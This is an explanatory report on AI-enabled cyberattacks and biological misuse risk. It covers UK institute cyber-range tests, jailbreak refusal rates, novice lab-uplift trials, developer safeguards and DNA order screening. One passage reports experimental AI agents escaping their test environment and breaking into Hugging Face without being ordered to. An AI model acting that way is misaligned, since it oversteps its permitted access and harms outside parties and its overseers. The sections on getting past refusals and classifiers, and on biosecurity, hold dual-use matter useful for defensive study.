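The shares are rough, because counting undetected breaches would raise them and one company can own several sites. A method that fails more than nine times in ten is of little use to a spy who needs one particular company's files, but at $4 an attempt it is very useful to a thief who will take anyone's credit cards, because he can try many targets. Small organisations that used to be safe because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time have lost that protection.

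Some attackers steal access to AI instead of paying for it. In September Google named the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. In several break-ins during 2026, the thieves ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's account, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. They also resell stolen access on underground sites. Amazon's decoy systems recorded what were probably ARTEX agents looking for keys to commercial AI models and using the stolen keys to pay for further searches.

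### The UK institute's simulated networks

Real incidents show what attackers have done, but rarely how hard the target was or how many attempts failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks and lets models attack them, so it can control how hard the target is and count the failed attempts.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes a chain of 32 steps to complete. It is small and undefended, its designers planted the weaknesses, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A later version of the model managed 6 of 10, according to AISI, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 3. The rise from 3 to 6 is by itself weak evidence that the later version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes almost one time in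 five. Its success on a second network, which no model had completed before, is stronger evidence. AISI also found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The network imitates that of a company doing sensitive research, with three separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and intrusion-detection software. AISI did not deliberately include a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected that no public model would complete Zero Energy in 2026.

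AISI announced on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than six in ten, because a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of achieving them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the fastest run cost about $50, the same as the Cairn hacker's average for a poorly defended website.

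AISI attached several caveats to the result, and they bear on different parts of it:

- The institute tested the models without their safeguards. The result therefore describes what the models can do, and a criminal using the public version would first have to get past its refusals.
- No people or AI systems were responding to alarms. The test cannot show whether a model would escape a competent security team.
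- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without any passwords. Zero Energy therefore gives little evidence about breaking in from outside, but the router did not hand them control of the research zone.
- One of Windows' own protections for stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest patches.

These conditions all made the task easier. Others made it harder than a typical attack, because the network had none of the forgotten machines and careless users common in real ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps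 likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies on their own.

When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the highest category, "Elite" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

Safeguards on OpenAI's models will matter less once open-weight models catch up. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind the leading models. AISI had put the gap at 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so on the newer estimate an open-weight equivalent would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027. But AISI based that estimate on models from before Mythos Preview, and cautioned that open-weight developers might not match more recent jumps as quickly.

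### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Khaama Press reports that the agents used exposed credentials and software flaws, as human criminals do. Nobody had ordered an attack. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the accusations.

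The incident also showed how safeguards can hinder a victim. When a closed American model refused to help Hugging Face against the attack, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). Supporters of open-weight models use this case to argue that such models help defenders more than attackers. They have a fair point about access in an emergency. But companies that arranged vetted access to closed models before an attack would not need an open-weight model for emergency help, while the attackers who run ARTEX on DeepSeek would still depend on one.

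### What has changed

The scale of intrusions has changed the most. One hacker attacked 1,200 sites in less than a month for the price of a used car. Intrusions have also become faster, though the three-hour record and the PaperCut case are extremes. The methods are mostly old. Google wrote that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same", and Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) likewise found that AI mostly added to existing methods. The South Korean banks, for example, lacked multifactor authentication, a second check that stops a thief who has only a password.

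Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-day vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Part of the rise may be due to attackers using AI, but part may also be due to defenders using it to detect attacks. Fagerland also watched the Cairn agents find an overlooked control panel at a large company and discover a subtle weakness in it. The agents reported that they exploited the weakness after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, did not consider this amateur work.

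There is less evidence on whether AI agents reduce the skill an attacker needs. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. But the Cairn hacker already knew something about hacking, since his short instructions listed preferred methods of attack, and GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker, and none of these incidents can substitute for a proper test of this.

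Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks involving AI since 2023, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). The site's editors stress that they count published reports. More companies now look for AI in attacks, and a report of an autonomous attack gets more attention than one about a better-written scam email. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

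The way researchers find these cases also biases the sample. They learned about exploit_agent, the Cairn hacker and the agent that chose its own targets because somebody, or the agent itself, had left files or controls open to the internet, which careful attackers don't do. AI companies can see what their own customers type, but not what someone does with an open-weight model on private hardware. The number of known cases is therefore probably too low, and the known attackers are probably less careful than the rest.

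### Defences

Haigh advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, disconnect those that don't need to be online, and replace or take offline old systems that can't be patched. He admits that none of this is new, but it is still the most useful advice because it removes the weak systems that the agents exploit. ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and staff apps. Multifactor authentication also makes a stolen password much less useful. The difficulty is patching quickly enough. The PaperCut attacker needed less than a week, whereas Kumari puts the average time to fix serious flaws in business applications at about 55 days.

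Until the patch is in place, defenders have to notice the intruder. Today's agents are easier to notice than they might be because they send bursts of requests and leave traces in code. Google expects them to become stealthier. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, argues that defenders will need their own agents because people cannot keep up. Google sells such a system, so it has an interest in the argument, but an alarm that nobody reads until morning cannot help stop an intrusion that takes three hours. CyberScoop reports that the FBI also plans to use AI to analyse malicious software and to decide which victims to warn first.

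AI companies can refuse requests and ban accounts. OpenAI reports that in its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why bans matter as well as refusals, and why OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Neither measure applies to people who use open-weight models, and banning a stolen account shuts out its rightful owner.

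OpenAI gives vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it answered 95% of advanced hacking requests in testing, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. Removing the ordinary model's outer filters raised its rate only to 2%, so most of the refusals came from the model's training.

Sharing information helps because the AI company sees only the prompts and the victim sees only the break-in. Anthropic warned the organisations that GTG-1002 had attacked, and the FBI published technical traces of ARTEX that any company can search for in its own records. For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's analysts sorted a year of misuse cases by the standard catalogue of attack techniques, and they gave some of the results to Verizon for its annual report on data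 breaches. They question judging how dangerous an attacker is by the sophistication or range of his techniques. An agent can now supply both, so the victim can no longer tell from a sophisticated break-in whether a government or an amateur was behind it.

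## Help for novices in biology: the 2025 laboratory trial and the developers' own tests

Making a biological weapon, unlike breaking into a computer network, takes weeks or months of work by hand in a laboratory, which a language model cannot do for an attacker. Amodei still worries more about biology than about any other misuse by individuals, because some biological agents could kill millions of people. The danger depends largely on how much AI models help people without training. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested this by giving 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks.

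### Ability and motive

Amodei argues that few people are both able and willing to carry out a biological attack. A person who could make and release a dangerous virus today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. Most people who want to kill large numbers of strangers lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a member trained in virology but still failed to make a biological weapon.

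An AI model that could guide an ordinary person through the work, correcting mistakes along the way, would supply the missing ability. Simple multiplication shows how much this could matter. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to cause a pandemic | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them who are able to | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| People both willing and able | 1 | 50 |
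| Share of those who would see it through | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected number of attacks | 0.02 | 1 |

In this example AI makes nobody more malicious, yet the number of people who are both willing and able rises fifty-fold.

Amodei thinks ability and motive rarely occur in the same person, even though many known terrorists are fairly well educated. If an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, however many unskilled people wanted to do the same. School shootings take little skill, and unskilled people commit them. He expects unskilled people to carry out biological attacks too if AI removes the need for expertise.

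### Who would see it through

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard raised, is that few people would make a biological weapon even if AI gave them the ability. The work could take months, even with an AI model explaining every step, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. The weapon might also infect its maker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have.

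The objection concerns the fourth row of the table. If would-be attackers act independently of one another, the expected 0.02 attacks before AI means a 2% chance of at least one, and the expected 1 attack after AI means a 63% chance. A lower follow-through rate reduces both expected numbers, but the number after AI is still fifty times the number before. Nobody has measured the real rate, but it would have to be tiny for the objection to be reassuring. At 1 in 50,000, for instance, the expected number of attacks after AI would be 0.001.

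Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Terrorists with an ideology can be extremely patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and a single success would be enough for a catastrophe. Motives also change. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology caused the shift. He thinks murderers copied whatever was in fashion. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

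This reply shows that the follow-through rate is above zero and could rise, but not how high it is. The point about fashions also supports the objection a little, since it means a crime can be within many people's reach for decades while hardly anyone commits it.

AI could also change the rate, since a project that takes less time needs less patience. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, asks whether a model could even motivate someone to cause harm. She considers this hard to test.

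### The trial

Evidence about uplift in biology has to come from experiments, because researchers have no real cases to examine comparable to the victims and log files of computer intrusions. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that people had used language models in attacks, but not in biological ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

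The early experiments tested planning and found that language models helped little. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, teams with and without a language model produced attack plans of about the same quality. Both studies used models that are now very old, and neither included laboratory work. The few studies that included it had ten participants or fewer.

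*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

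The participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks used low-risk materials to model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol and no teaching apart from safety training. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, so blocked answers do not explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

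The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body). In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

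### What the interval permits

So few participants finished that the main comparison provides little information. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead of the internet group. The researchers had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. A separate panel of specialists and successful forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because far fewer finished, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

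Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The range extends from AI reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it, and includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

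The trial did not settle whether AI helps novices. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but most of it lies above 1, and the statistical model puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. Very large effects are unlikely, since a tenfold improvement, which would have transformed what novices can do, is far outside the interval. This conclusion deserves slightly less confidence than usual because the researchers decided on the pooled analysis after the trial.

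For the three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Even at 2.35, the internet group's 6.6% success rate would rise only to about 15%, so most novices would still fail. In the invented example, a multiplier of 2.35 would raise the number of willing and able people from one to two or three, instead of to 50. The fifty-fold increase would require AI models far more useful than those of mid-2025.

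That comparison is loose, because the trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or work in secret, and they completed the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Some of the tasks were also simpler than those an attacker would face. These added difficulties would lower an attacker's chances with or without AI.

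About one novice in 15 in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. This result also gives later trials a baseline for measuring improvement. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author of the trial writes that specialists had disagreed strongly about this baseline. He suggests that a gain of, for example, 15 percentage points over it would give a clearer idea of what the uplift means for biosecurity.

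### Why written tests and bench work disagree

The trial surprised people because AI models were already beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The answers are meant to be hard to find on the web.

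In such a test, an expert has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in technical language. A novice may not realise that anything is wrong. When asking for help, he may leave out a detail that the model needs, and he cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify a problem that they could not describe. However, people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so asking more questions would not necessarily have helped.

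A written test also gives credit for each correct answer, while a laboratory procedure can fail because of one mistake. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time averages 90% on a test about them but completes all ten only about 35% of the time.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as how to handle samples without contaminating them and how healthy cells look. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show the movements. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

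The models gave a lot of bad advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not have been the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They focused on a core task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

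The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did complete it. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more capable in general. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have made the AI group much more successful than the internet group at this task, instead of slightly less.

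Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is the closest thing to an update of the trial, and it makes greater uplift likely. The size of the increase is unknown because nobody tested the new advice in a laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio also dispute how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, although it was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But basic skills were not enough for most participants in the other two core tasks, at which fewer than one in five succeeded in either group.

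AI has helped novices more with computer-based work than with bench work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of eight sets of digital biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The newsletter post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Both descriptions are fair, but a fourfold gain matters less when the starting point is so low.

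People who already have laboratory skills may gain more. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a laboratory protocol over several rounds of real experiments. The model could learn from each result, whereas a novice often cannot tell whether an experiment failed because the advice was wrong or because it was carried out badly. METR wants trials with teams of experts for this reason, but warns that such trials would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure.

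### The missing trial of 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, separate from any one release, to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative. Active Site has promised to repeat its experiment.

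There should be enough money for more trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in the autumn of 2026 with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The public money alone would pay for dozens of trials at the price of the 2025 one. METR considers the shortage of people who can organise such trials a bigger problem than the cost.

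### What the developers concluded

Anthropic ran its own trial in 2025, which tested only planning. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. These details come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which found no comparable trial at six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

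Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, by Anthropic's measurements, mid-2025 models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A doubling is consistent with the laboratory trial's interval, while a tripling lies just outside it. But the two kinds of measurement are not equivalent, because a grader can judge whether a plan looks sound, while the laboratory trial showed how much can go wrong when people carry one out. Small groups also give imprecise results, because one unusually good or bad plan can move the average.

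Anthropic acted on its results under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

The same experiment can justify both "we found no significant uplift" and "we cannot rule out dangerous uplift". A scientific paper normally assumes there is no effect until the evidence is strong enough to show one. Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. For a risk of this size that is the more sensible rule, since unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy some users, while missing ones could contribute to a catastrophe.

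In 2026 Anthropic began to distinguish between known and novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, defines the lower threshold, CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

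In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic believed, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability.

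These verdicts are less precise than the word "threshold" suggests. *Section 2* of the same notes explains that the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 relies less on yes-or-no tests and more on an overall assessment of risk. One reason is that Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on many of the concrete tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Anthropic has to use its own judgement instead, even though it profits from releasing the model. An independent laboratory trial would be a useful check on that judgement.

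### The safeguards and their cost

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. Claude's constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses in training, mostly describes values but absolutely forbids help with making biological weapons. Because users can get round any model's training, Anthropic added classifiers in mid-2025. The ASL-3 rules also require stricter security, to make the model harder to steal and run without either safeguard.

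Amodei says the classifiers are there to prevent detailed guidance over weeks or months, not to stop every dangerous fact. So he does not count it as a defeat of the whole system when someone extracts a single fact, such as a virus's published genome, though some people claim it is. An attacker who needs weeks of help must get past the classifiers repeatedly, so Anthropic looks especially for "universal" jailbreaks, which get around the model's restrictions in general.

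False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one biological question in a million comes from someone planning an attack and that a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless question in a thousand. It would block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Any filter for something very rare has this problem. Vaccine researchers are especially likely to have their questions blocked, because they ask many of the same questions as an attacker. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because classifiers take months to build and early use helps to reduce false alarms.

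Classifiers are also expensive to run. If they make up 5% of running costs, a company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models could save $500 million by switching them off. The company would keep all of that saving, while an attack would mostly harm people who are not its customers. Amodei compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, though everyone would be safer if all of them kept theirs. Some AI companies had no classifiers of this kind in January 2026, and no rule required the others to keep theirs.

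Lawsuits and bad publicity give companies some reason not to drop their safeguards, but an attacker needs only one capable model without them. Amodei hopes that voluntary standards and outside testing will help. He expects that governments will ultimately have to act, starting with rules on transparency, and thinks that legislation specifically on biological weapons may soon be justified.

Legislation would not fix open-weight models that are already public. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found them nearly as capable as the leading closed models, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra is unsure they will ever succeed. Because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months, refusals and classifiers mainly delay a determined person until the same help is available elsewhere.

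Delay is still useful if other defences improve in the meantime. Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step". An attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Her team therefore recommends safeguards at every stage, including checks by companies that make DNA to order, monitoring that detects misuse early, and the ability to respond quickly and trace an attack to its source.

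## From AI-designed genomes to physical DNA: design tools, order screening and public health defences

Chatbots mostly help people follow methods that biologists already know. Models trained on DNA instead of text have written genomes that never existed in nature, some of which worked. In both cases the output is only information until someone turns it into physical DNA, and the companies that make DNA to order can refuse. If they don't, the remaining defences are public health measures: detecting outbreaks early, cleaning the air, wearing respirators and making vaccines quickly.

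### Working viruses from a genome language model

A genome language model learns from millions of genomes to predict the next of DNA's four chemical letters, and can then write new sequences letter by letter. Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. The group first released its results in September 2025. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

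The models had learned from DNA across all domains of life, including more than 2 million phage genomes. The group trained them further on about 15,000 genomes from the family of ΦX174, an 11-gene phage that biologists have studied for decades, and used ΦX174 itself as a template. The models then generated thousands of candidate genomes. After filtering these by computer, the group synthesised nearly 300 and found that 16, or about 5%, produced working phages. That is a good result for a first attempt, because a single wrong letter can make a genome useless.

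Doctors are interested in using phages to treat bacterial infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria also evolve resistance to phages. King and colleagues tested a mixture of their designs on two strains of *E. coli* that resisted ΦX174. The mixture rapidly overcame the resistance, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives of ΦX174 did not. So far the method has worked only on harmless laboratory bacteria. If it also works on bacteria that cause disease, a hospital could order new phages whenever the old ones stopped working.

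The group took two main precautions. It chose phages partly because they don't infect people, as Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* explains. Evo's developers had also excluded from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. This makes Evo much worse at writing viruses that could harm people. But Evo's parameters are public, so the omission protects less against experts who can train the model further.

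The step from phages to human viruses is also large. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory showed that it worked, though it adds that the barriers are shrinking. Hie's group could test hundreds of designs because bacteria grow quickly in a dish and the whole process is harmless. Dish experiments can't show whether a virus would spread between people, so a designer of human viruses would get far less feedback.

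### The enzyme discovery credited to Claude

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in phages. The company's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of the bacterial system behind CRISPR, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic suspected it had found a new way to edit genes.

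Outside experts called the finding interesting but early. Nobody has established what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only the pattern next to it as new. People chose the subject of the search and did the laboratory experiments.

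A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that even the pattern was not new. He and his colleagues had studied the system for four years without publishing, and he said they had found the pattern more than a year earlier. They had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had told it their key findings in the process. Mestre asked whether Anthropic had trained later models on this information. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. No evidence contradicts this, but Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders cannot retrace the search.

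If Anthropic is right, its agents independently found in less than a day something that had taken specialists much longer, which would be a real contribution even though they were not the first to find it. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the same analysis. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they used almost 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten working years. On those figures, the agents were faster because there were so many of them, and each achieved much less per hour than the scientist would. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude contributed even less. In either case, AI found a promising lead in existing data, and people still have to do laboratory experiments to learn what it means.

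### Known dangers and new ones

AI that guides novices through known methods increases the number of people who can do something dangerous, while AI that helps experts discover new methods could make possible an attack that nobody can carry out today. Few people have the training, equipment and money to use the second kind of help, but some of them work for governments with secret weapons programmes.

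The two risks also call for different defences. DNA manufacturers can check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences, which helps stop a novice from copying a known virus, but a truly new design might not resemble anything on the list. On present evidence, the list covers the more urgent risk, because known pathogens are dangerous enough for most attackers and nobody has shown that AI can design a worse one.

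Mirror life is the extreme case of a new danger. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for all such molecules. Immune systems and phages, the viruses that keep bacterial populations in check, recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so both might fail to stop it.

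In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They warned that mirror bacteria could spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They wrote that nobody should create such bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. They thought the ability to create them was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

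The date when a mirror bacterium could be built and the danger it would pose are both uncertain. Nobody has built one, so the scientists had to infer its behaviour from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. It might grow poorly, for instance, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Amodei fears that powerful AI could work out how to make one much sooner than people would. AI could certainly shorten the desk work, but each of the missing advances also needs experiments, which would still take time. The recommendation to stop now is sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, because little would be lost. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without making a living mirror cell.

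### Why DNA orders are a checkpoint

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone unless someone produces the DNA, which biologists have usually ordered online from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. The companies can therefore check each order, whether the buyer got help from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to prevent pandemics, call synthetic DNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for this reason in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

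In DNA synthesis screening, a company checks both the order and the customer. It first compares the ordered DNA with sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, it checks whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want that DNA. A match can be innocent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need DNA from dangerous viruses. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the 2024 US rules (2025), companies should also report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their own computers. In 2025, researchers reported that AI-altered sequences could get past the screening software, and its makers then largely patched this weakness.

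Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the following years, and US government guidance came later.

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the voluntary screening of DNA orders by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 companies. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 36 shipped the order, including 12 of the 13 in the industry's own screening consortium. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Kevin Esvelt, who led the test, mainly blames governments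 for not making screening compulsory, since many of the companies were already screening at their own expense.

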